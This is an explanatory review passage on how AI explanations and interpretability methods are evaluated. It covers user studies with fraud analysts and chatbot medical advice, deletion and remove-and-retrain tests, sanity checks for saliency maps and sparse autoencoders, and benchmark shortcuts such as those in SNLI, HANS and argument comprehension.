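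To calculate lost revenue, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraud costs three times the value of the transaction, because it leads to refunds, fees and more fraud. They put the cost of blocking an honest customer at 0.8 times the value, based on a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing later business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). They expressed the total as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

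| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
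| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 study, the risk score made analysts less accurate (p = .08), and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2024 study, the score made them more accurate (p = .03). Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change the revenue lost, but SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not help and made things worse because speed matters to the business.

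They call this a drastically different conclusion from that of the earlier study, which they say found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, and that analysts were most accurate with neither score nor explanation. So neither study established that explanations improved decisions once analysts had the score. The studies disagree most clearly about whether the score itself made analysts more accurate.

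The share of fraud alone can change which condition looks best. Accuracy is the share of fraud in the sample times the proportion of frauds caught, plus the share of honest transactions times the proportion approved. In the 2021 experiment, analysts with only the data caught 35.9 per cent of frauds and approved 84.3 per cent of honest transactions. At 15 per cent fraud, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3 = 77 per cent. The same calculation gives 72 per cent with the score and 78 to 80 per cent with explanations. Accuracy would then have been slightly higher with explanations than with the data alone, instead of lower, although analysts might decide differently if they knew that fraud was rare. The score would still have lowered accuracy, so the share of fraud doesn't explain why the score raised accuracy in 2024.

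The choice of measure also matters. LIME had the highest accuracy in 2024 and the highest loss of revenue, although the differences between explanation methods were not significant. Someone who approved every transaction would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If frauds and honest transactions had the same average value, that person would have lost about 13 per cent of the revenue (3 × 0.15 ÷ (4 × 0.85), where the 4 is the sale plus three times its value in later business).

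Explanations also made the analysts more confident. The share of decisions they said they were sure about rose by more than 10 percentage points compared with the score alone. They were less confident with the fake explanations, so unlike the chess players they could tell real explanations from empty ones, but their decisions were about equally good with both. Their ratings may have reflected whether an explanation made sense rather than whether it helped.

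The 2024 experiment is more realistic, but it does not isolate the effect of realism because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once. With only three analysts, they also had to run the conditions in sequence, so the analysts may have become faster or learned to ignore explanations along the way. The times include an assumed ten minutes for each transaction referred to a senior colleague. Analysts referred 5.9 per cent of transactions without the score and 2.2 per cent with it, so this assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

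### Testing the system without its users

Many evaluations are done without users, on the assumption that a system's knowledge will reach them. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this assumption in a randomized trial of medical advice, published in Nature Medicine. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The 1,298 British participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

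According to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the models on their own identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 per cent. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them. People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

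Much of the gap came from the conversation. A model tested alone gets the facts of the case in its prompt, whereas a patient has to decide which facts to type. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and that its replies mixed good advice with bad. When one participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. When another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room.

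Exam-style benchmarks can't detect this failure because an exam question already contains the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients and found that neither these simulated conversations nor standard medical benchmarks predicted how real people would fail.

The trial was itself a proxy, because it used made-up cases instead of real illness. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University says people may ask about a made-up case differently from how they would ask about their own health. OpenAI told CNA that it had phased out the model it had in the trial and that its current ones answer health questions much better. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R) are old by now, and a newer one might ask patients better questions. Only another trial with people could show whether it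 does, because the old models already identified nearly every condition when tested alone.

Other kinds of work show a similar gap between an AI's own score and what people achieve with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with an AI generally did better than people without one, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred mainly when the task was to make a decision, and results were better when it was to create something.

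### Language models in place of participants

Simulated participants would be much cheaper than real ones, and language models have simulated people better in other fields than they simulated patients. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites one project that used language models to reproduce about 75 per cent of 156 psychology and management experiments, and another that reproduced eight of nine classic experiments on how people manage business operations. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a correlation above .90 between the moral judgements of people and models.

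These results are impressive, but they may overstate how well simulation would work for a new question. A model's training data may have included the published experiments or discussions of them. A researcher who knows only that about three quarters of simulations match the human results also can't tell whether the next one will match without running the human experiment.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a test of a system that infers how people like to write, run with both real participants and ones simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated participants did not reproduce the biases of the real ones and had biases of their own, so the two experiments led to different findings. The paper presents this as a warning about experimental design, not as a reason to give up simulation.

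Researchers who simulate participants also have to choose the model, the description of the person it should imitate, the wording of the questions, the order of the options and the format of the answer. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites studies in which each of these choices affected the results. Someone who tries several combinations and reports the one that gives the expected answer can support almost any conclusion, even without meaning to. Comparing the simulation with human data guards against this only if the data come from a situation similar to the intended use. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists earlier comparisons, including one between simulated offers in bargaining games and records from small-scale societies. A match in that comparison is little evidence about how doctors will use an explanation.

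Simulated participants may suit simulation tasks better than people do. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of a person. GPT-4 received ten examples of another model's answers with explanations, then predicted how likely that model was to answer yes to a new question. Averaged over 12 topics, no explanation method clearly improved its predictions, which fits with the small or uncertain effects that Hase and Bansal found for most methods with students. Mills and colleagues also found broad agreement between GPT-4 and human evaluators, with some exceptions, so they recommend using GPT-4 this way for quick screening alongside human studies.

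Simulated participants are probably less suitable for decision tasks, because a language model processes everything in its prompt, while people sometimes skip explanations. To reproduce this, the researcher would already have to know how often people skip them and build that rate into the simulation.

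## Scoring explanations without people

GPT-4 can replace a participant in a simulation task, but the task is still designed for people. Researchers can also score explanations without a real or simulated person trying to use them. They can compare an explanation with reasons people wrote earlier, or delete the inputs it marks as important and measure how much the output changes. For explanations of a network's internal parts, they can have one language model label each part and another check the labels. All of these methods are practical to repeat for thousands of explanations.

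### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation lists the words that supposedly decided each answer. People have already marked the words they think justify the right answer. The score is the overlap between the two sets, and researchers take a high overlap as a sign of a good explanation. If people marked four words and the explanation lists five, with three in common, the explanation contains 75 per cent of the words people marked, and 60 per cent of the words it lists are ones people marked.

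*UNIREX* (2021), which trains models to mark the words that explain their outputs, treats overlap with the words people marked as a measure of plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. A plausible explanation need not be faithful to what produced the output. Suppose people mark "dull" and "lifeless" as the reasons a review is negative, but the model classifies it as negative because it mentions a director whose films got bad reviews in the training data. An explanation that marks "dull" and "lifeless" would get a perfect score even though it is wrong about the model. Marking the director's name would score zero, although it would show the developer what to fix.

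Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness or don't say which one they are testing. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will wrongly believe that it describes the model's reasoning. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human-written answers. People who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation, and human-written answers reflect what the model should do rather than what it does.

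They apply the same argument to success on the target task. In their made-up example, an explanation highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the model more when the explanation looks sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's answer. Such a system might satisfy a hospital that only wants more accurate diagnoses, but it would badly mislead a developer who wants to repair the model. So even a perfect experiment with doctors would measure only how useful the explanations are to doctors, not whether they are faithful to the model.

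Human reasons are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied automatic tests designed for machine explanations to human-marked reasons from six datasets, and reported that both the reasons and the tests can fail to work as intended. For example, a person who has found one damning sentence in a review may see no need to mark the next one, while a model may use both.

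### Deleting the inputs marked as important

A deletion test needs only the model, an input and an explanation that marks parts of it. The researcher removes the marked parts, runs the model again and sees how much its answer changes. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, *x* the whole input and *r* the marked words, the two most common scores for text are:

- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)
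- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Suppose the model gives a 90 per cent probability that a review is negative, and the explanation marks the word "dreadful". Removing that word lowers the probability to 35 per cent, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 85 per cent, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the marked words should be both necessary and enough for the prediction.

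The calculation uses no human opinion, which meets Jacovi and Goldberg's main requirement. But they point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to classify it as negative, removing one doesn't change the output, so an explanation that correctly marks only "awful" gets a comprehensiveness score of zero.

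Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If a researcher covers a dog's ears with a black square and the model stops recognizing the dog, the ears may have been important, or the square itself may have caused the error. Covering random patches of the same size gives a useful comparison, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a square over the dog's face may make the image less like the training data than a square over the grass would.

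Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to retrain the model, a procedure they called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Blank out the most important pixels, say the top half.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after blanking out random pixels.

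The new model was trained on images with blank pixels, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data where they knew which inputs were informative. With the worst possible ranking, which put the informative inputs last, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed the other 75 per cent.

Retraining creates a different problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because the new model isn't the one the explanation was about. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that conclusions about the new model may not hold for the original. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information about the right answer remains in the altered data. If the original model used only "dreadful", a model retrained without that word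 can learn to use "awful" and do just as well, so a faithful explanation would seem to have failed. Hooker and colleagues therefore treat a drop in accuracy as good evidence for an explanation but don't treat the lack of a drop as good evidence against it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, although the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. The choice between ROAR and ordinary deletion depends on the question. Ordinary deletion tests the model being explained, but on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR is better at showing which input features are informative than which ones a particular model used.

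### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too seldom stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. A heat map that highlights a cat's ears seems to explain why a network recognized the cat, because people already think of ears as typical of cats. If the map had highlighted the whiskers, it would have seemed just as convincing. Leavitt and Morcos also blamed the appeal of attractive pictures and a lack of numerical measures and controlled experiments with people.

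One example, from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random visual noise, like the static on an old television. A common way to visualize a neuron is to compute the image that would activate it most. For this neuron, the result may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise it responds to.

A good way to test an explanation method is to run it where the property it is meant to detect is absent. For example, researchers can apply a method meant to reveal what a network has learned to an untrained network. If the results look the same as those from the trained network, they can't be evidence of learning.

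In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps without human judges. These are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output. Many saliency methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. For a simple model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a change in what the model has learned changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this also held for real networks. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either layer after layer until the whole network was random or in only one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "teapot".

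Leavitt and Morcos recount that many methods produced nearly identical maps in both conditions. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two that failed despite doing well on other measures. People had probably found the maps convincing because outlines of objects look meaningful.

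*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from its maps for a random network. The method probably failed earlier because a photograph with one prominent object leaves little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. This restores some confidence in the method, but it doesn't justify the conclusions people had drawn from attractive maps of single objects.

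This outcome fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful in general. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find a case in which it is wrong.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Saliency maps describe a network's inputs, but researchers who want to know what happens inside the network now often use sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and using only a few at a time.

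A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the active features. For activations *x*:

- *z* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)
- *x* ≈ *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* and *d*ⱼ is its direction. The function *f* sets most strengths to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ), which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each autoencoder rewrote 2,304 activations as 73,728 possible features, of which about 160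 were active at a time in the main comparison.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers score autoencoders indirectly. They usually report reconstruction as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. They report sparsity as the number of active features. They reason that if the activations are sums of a few concepts, an autoencoder that can rebuild them from a few features has probably found those concepts.

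Automated interpretability scores test whether a feature has a recognizable meaning. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and had it write a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The score is the second copy's accuracy, so random guessing would give 0.50. This is a simulation task in which both the explainer and the participant are language models.

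This procedure can give a high score to a feature that misses most examples of the concept it is supposed to represent. A feature for harmful requests might respond to only one in ten of them and still score well, because the passages that don't activate it are random text and seldom contain harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having a language model write new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature. Among 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages don't explain these failures, since human raters judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it. But 94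 per cent of the high-scoring features responded to more than half of the new passages, so for most of them the score was not seriously misleading in this respect.

### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test to sparse autoencoders. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

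- the normal trained model
- the model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original token vectors
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that the same word looked different each time

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large Llama model wrote the descriptions and then judged whether highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is again 0.50.

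For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The difference was clearer in the smallest model, and other researchers had already found that automated interpretability could separate trained from random single-layer transformers. So the score sometimes detects learning, but it worked least well in the larger models, which matter most in practice.

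The features suggest why. In one randomized model, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". A network can have such a feature without learning anything, as long as it gives each token the same vector every time, even a random one. This also explains why the control scored so badly, since its tokens had no consistent vectors.

The scores were therefore right in a narrow sense, because many features of the random models did respond to something predictable, but they don't show that the model had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, while in randomized models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This measure is also automatic and takes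 little compute, and it detected a difference that the usual score had missed. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. One type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

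This was a hard test. Heap and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery, with suitable settings, on easier data with 512 directions, 256 dimensions and about five directions active at a time. But if the same explained variance can occur with 43 per cent or 7 per cent recovery, researchers can't use it alone to judge how much an autoencoder has found.

For the real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with three versions that couldn't learn freely. The first had decoder directions fixed at random values. The second had decoder directions that could move only a little from their random starting points. The third had random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active.

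They also used two further scores. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new ones (chance is 0.50). Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. These are the averages over three training runs for one type of autoencoder:

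| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But those figures come from different random versions, and no single version did that well on both. Across all their comparisons on two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 cases for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training does raise the scores, but often by so little that a good score is weak evidence of learning. In probing, an autoencoder with random directions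 scored 0.19 above chance and a trained one 0.22. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to track almost any concept, even if the directions are random.

The automated interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Autoencoders with nearly random directions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for trained ones, but their encoders were still free to learn. Scores were lower when the researchers randomized the encoder, with only about 30 per cent of features above 0.7.

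The "nearly random" directions could also still change considerably during training. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). It could therefore reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept at right angles to where it started, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with completely fixed directions it was 0.55. At least some of the "nearly random" version's good performance therefore probably came from what it had learned. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

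### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Researchers can also judge an autoencoder by whether it helps with a task they already know how to do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose probing, in which a small classifier is trained to predict something about a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a language model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and compared classifiers trained on up to 128 autoencoder features with five ordinary types of classifier trained directly on the activations, including one as simple as logistic regression.

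To test whether autoencoder classifiers help, researchers selected the method that did best on each dataset's validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the options and once without. This imitates a practitioner who can choose any method, and it prevents researchers from picking the winner after seeing the test results. With plenty of data, the procedure selected an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without them. Autoencoders also didn't help on average when data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature identified mentions of living rooms almost perfectly in English (0.99, where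 chance is 0.50) but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the phrase into French.

Earlier researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspect a weak comparison may have produced it. Their autoencoder classifiers beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets when they read only the last token of each text. When the classifiers could use every token, the share rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary methods also had a good way to use every token.

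Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness. Even an autoencoder that had found a model's true concepts might offer little advantage in probing, because logistic regression can find a useful direction when someone supplies labelled examples. A list of readable features may be more valuable to a developer who doesn't yet know what to look for and so has no labels to supply.

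Kantamneni and colleagues found that one autoencoder feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Most of the disputed sentences they examined were mislabelled. Another feature showed that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. The researchers later found that logistic regression could also have exposed both problems, but they had first noticed them by reading autoencoder features, for which tools and descriptions already existed.

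They also list three studies in which autoencoders helped with a practical task. In one, researchers used the features to find and remove bias from a classifier. In another, they found undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. In the third, autoencoders were better than other methods at stopping a language model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single case, the quality of the comparisons varied, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since deprioritized its own sparse autoencoder work. These successes are still stronger evidence than a high interpretability score, because a random autoencoder could match them only by actually removing the bias or stopping the regular expressions.

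## Benchmarks that can be passed without understanding

Sparse autoencoders with random parts scored respectably because the metrics rewarded things that took little learning. Several popular tests of language understanding had a similar weakness. In 2018 and 2019, researchers showed that models did well on them by picking up on patterns in how people had written the questions. Later work raised the worry that even a carefully written test that exposes a confused student may not expose a confused model, because people and models may fail in different ways.

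### How a shortcut arises

Many of these benchmarks use a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). This seems to require understanding both sentences, so researchers took a high score as evidence of understanding.

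Suppose a developer shows a crowdworker the premise "A man is repairing a bicycle outside a shop" and asks for one hypothesis of each kind. The worker writes:

- Entailment: "A person is outdoors."
- Neutral: "The man is repairing the bicycle because he has a race tomorrow."
- Contradiction: "Nobody is outside the shop."

A model can often guess the third answer from the word "nobody". Denying that anyone is there is a quick way to contradict a description of a scene, and other workers will think of it too. If 100 hypotheses in the training data contain "nobody" and 90 of them are contradictions, a model that labels all 100 as contradictions will be right 90 times without reading a premise. Training strengthens whatever reduces errors, and a single word is much easier to find than a relation between two sentences. The test items come from the same workers, so the rule also works on the test.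 A regularity that lets a model answer correctly without the target property is called a *shortcut*.

The rule that "nobody" signals a contradiction fails on items from outside the benchmark. If the premise is "The street outside the shop is empty", then "Nobody is outside the shop" is true, but the model still calls it a contradiction. Each item in the benchmark is sound, but the workers who wrote them included too few like this one.

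### Answering from half the input

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model could do using only cues in the hypotheses. They used SNLI and MultiNLI, two large inference benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. They trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It was right 67 per cent of the time on SNLI and about 53 per cent on MultiNLI, whereas always giving the most common label would have been right about 35 per cent of the time.

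Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", neutral ones added reasons and adjectives, and contradictions used "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" (which contradicts almost any activity). Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were neutral. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from SNLI's instructions. The example there turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral.

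*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten inference datasets in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. The other four showed no problem on this particular test.

If a model scores well on half the input, a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the whole item may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into easy items, which their half-input classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw the whole item scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, 93.4 per cent on the easy items and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on such shortcuts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

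The second conclusion is safer than the first. A score of 72.7 per cent is about twice what guessing would give, so the model must have made considerable use of the premise. The classifier got every hard item wrong, which means the cues in those items tend to favour a wrong answer, and even a model that used the cues only to break ties would lose points on them. The model's true level of skill probably lies between its hard score and its overall score.

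### Balancing the cues

A more direct test changes the items so that the cues stop working. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this with a benchmark of short arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. For example:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
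- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
- Assumption A: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Assumption B: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The right answer is A. Choosing it seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, concluded from early experiments that a system could not solve the task just by looking at which words occur. But BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, scored 77 per cent in the best of 20 training runs, close to the average of about 80 per cent for untrained people.

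Niven and Kao looked for words that occurred in one assumption but not the other. The strongest cue was "not", which did so in 64 per cent of the items, and the assumption containing it was right in 61 per cent of those. A model that followed this rule and guessed elsewhere would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 57 per cent. This is well short of BERT's 77 per cent, so BERT must have combined many weaker cues. When Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to evaluate, BERT still scored up to 71 per cent.

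They then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the same reason supports it only under assumption B. A model that ignores the claim picks the same assumption in both versions and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50 per cent whatever cues it has learned. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50 per cent and never scored above 53.

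Niven and Kao also tried to account for the 77 per cent by adding small gains from the reason and the claim to the 71 per cent from assumptions alone. This is less convincing because it compares the best runs. In a typical run, BERT did worse when it saw the reason or the claim along with the assumptions than when it saw only the assumptions. The balanced test, which doesn't depend on that sum, shows that whatever BERT had learned from this data was useless when the correct answer depended on the claim. This doesn't rule out BERT learning to evaluate arguments, since it had only 1,210 training items and an easier way to do well on them.

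McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed which shortcut models had learned and built a test for it. In inference data, a hypothesis whose words all come from the premise is usually entailed. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking for shared words, but it would also wrongly label "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing "The actor paid the judge". McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items in MultiNLI that supported the shared-words rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

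Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower rules, one for hypotheses that repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for those that repeat a complete grammatical unit. McCoy and colleagues chose plausible sentences and verbs that were common in the training data, so that unfamiliar material wouldn't explain a failure.

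Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule worked. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, although guessing would have given 50 per cent. This pattern is more informative than a low score because a model that had general difficulty with the sentences would have made errors in both halves, whereas these models made them almost entirely where the rule gave the wrong answer. BERT did use more than shared words in some cases. Among the examples where the rule failed, it got 39 per cent right when the premise joined two people with "and", but none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

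McCoy and colleagues mostly attribute the problem to the training data, because other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects when a task required it. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the problem. However, this makes HANS a weaker test, since a model could then pass by learning the templates.

### How later models did

Developers responded with tests meant to resist shortcuts. For *Adversarial NLI*, people wrote inference items in three rounds, trying each time to fool a strong current model. The results in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) include RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on the new items with and without the premise:

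| Test items | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 71.3% | 51.0% |
| Round 2 | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| Round 3 | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| SNLI | 83.5% | 47.0% |

In the last two rounds, seeing the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about one percentage point. The same training gave it about 86 per cent on MultiNLI, so poor training data doesn't explain the small gain. The items were too hard for it, and nearly all of its score above chance (33 per cent) could have come from cues in the hypothesis. A test can therefore be very difficult and still be a poor measure of the target property, because the few points models get may come from shortcuts.

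These results are little guide to how current models behave. The models of 2018 and 2019 were trained for inference on hundreds of thousands of items written by one group of workers, then tested on items written by the same group. Current chatbots usually have much broader training, so they are less likely to learn one group's habits, although their training data may contain the test items themselves. The methods are still useful because hiding half of the input takes almost no effort and reversing the claim can be used to test any model.

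### Tests that were made for people

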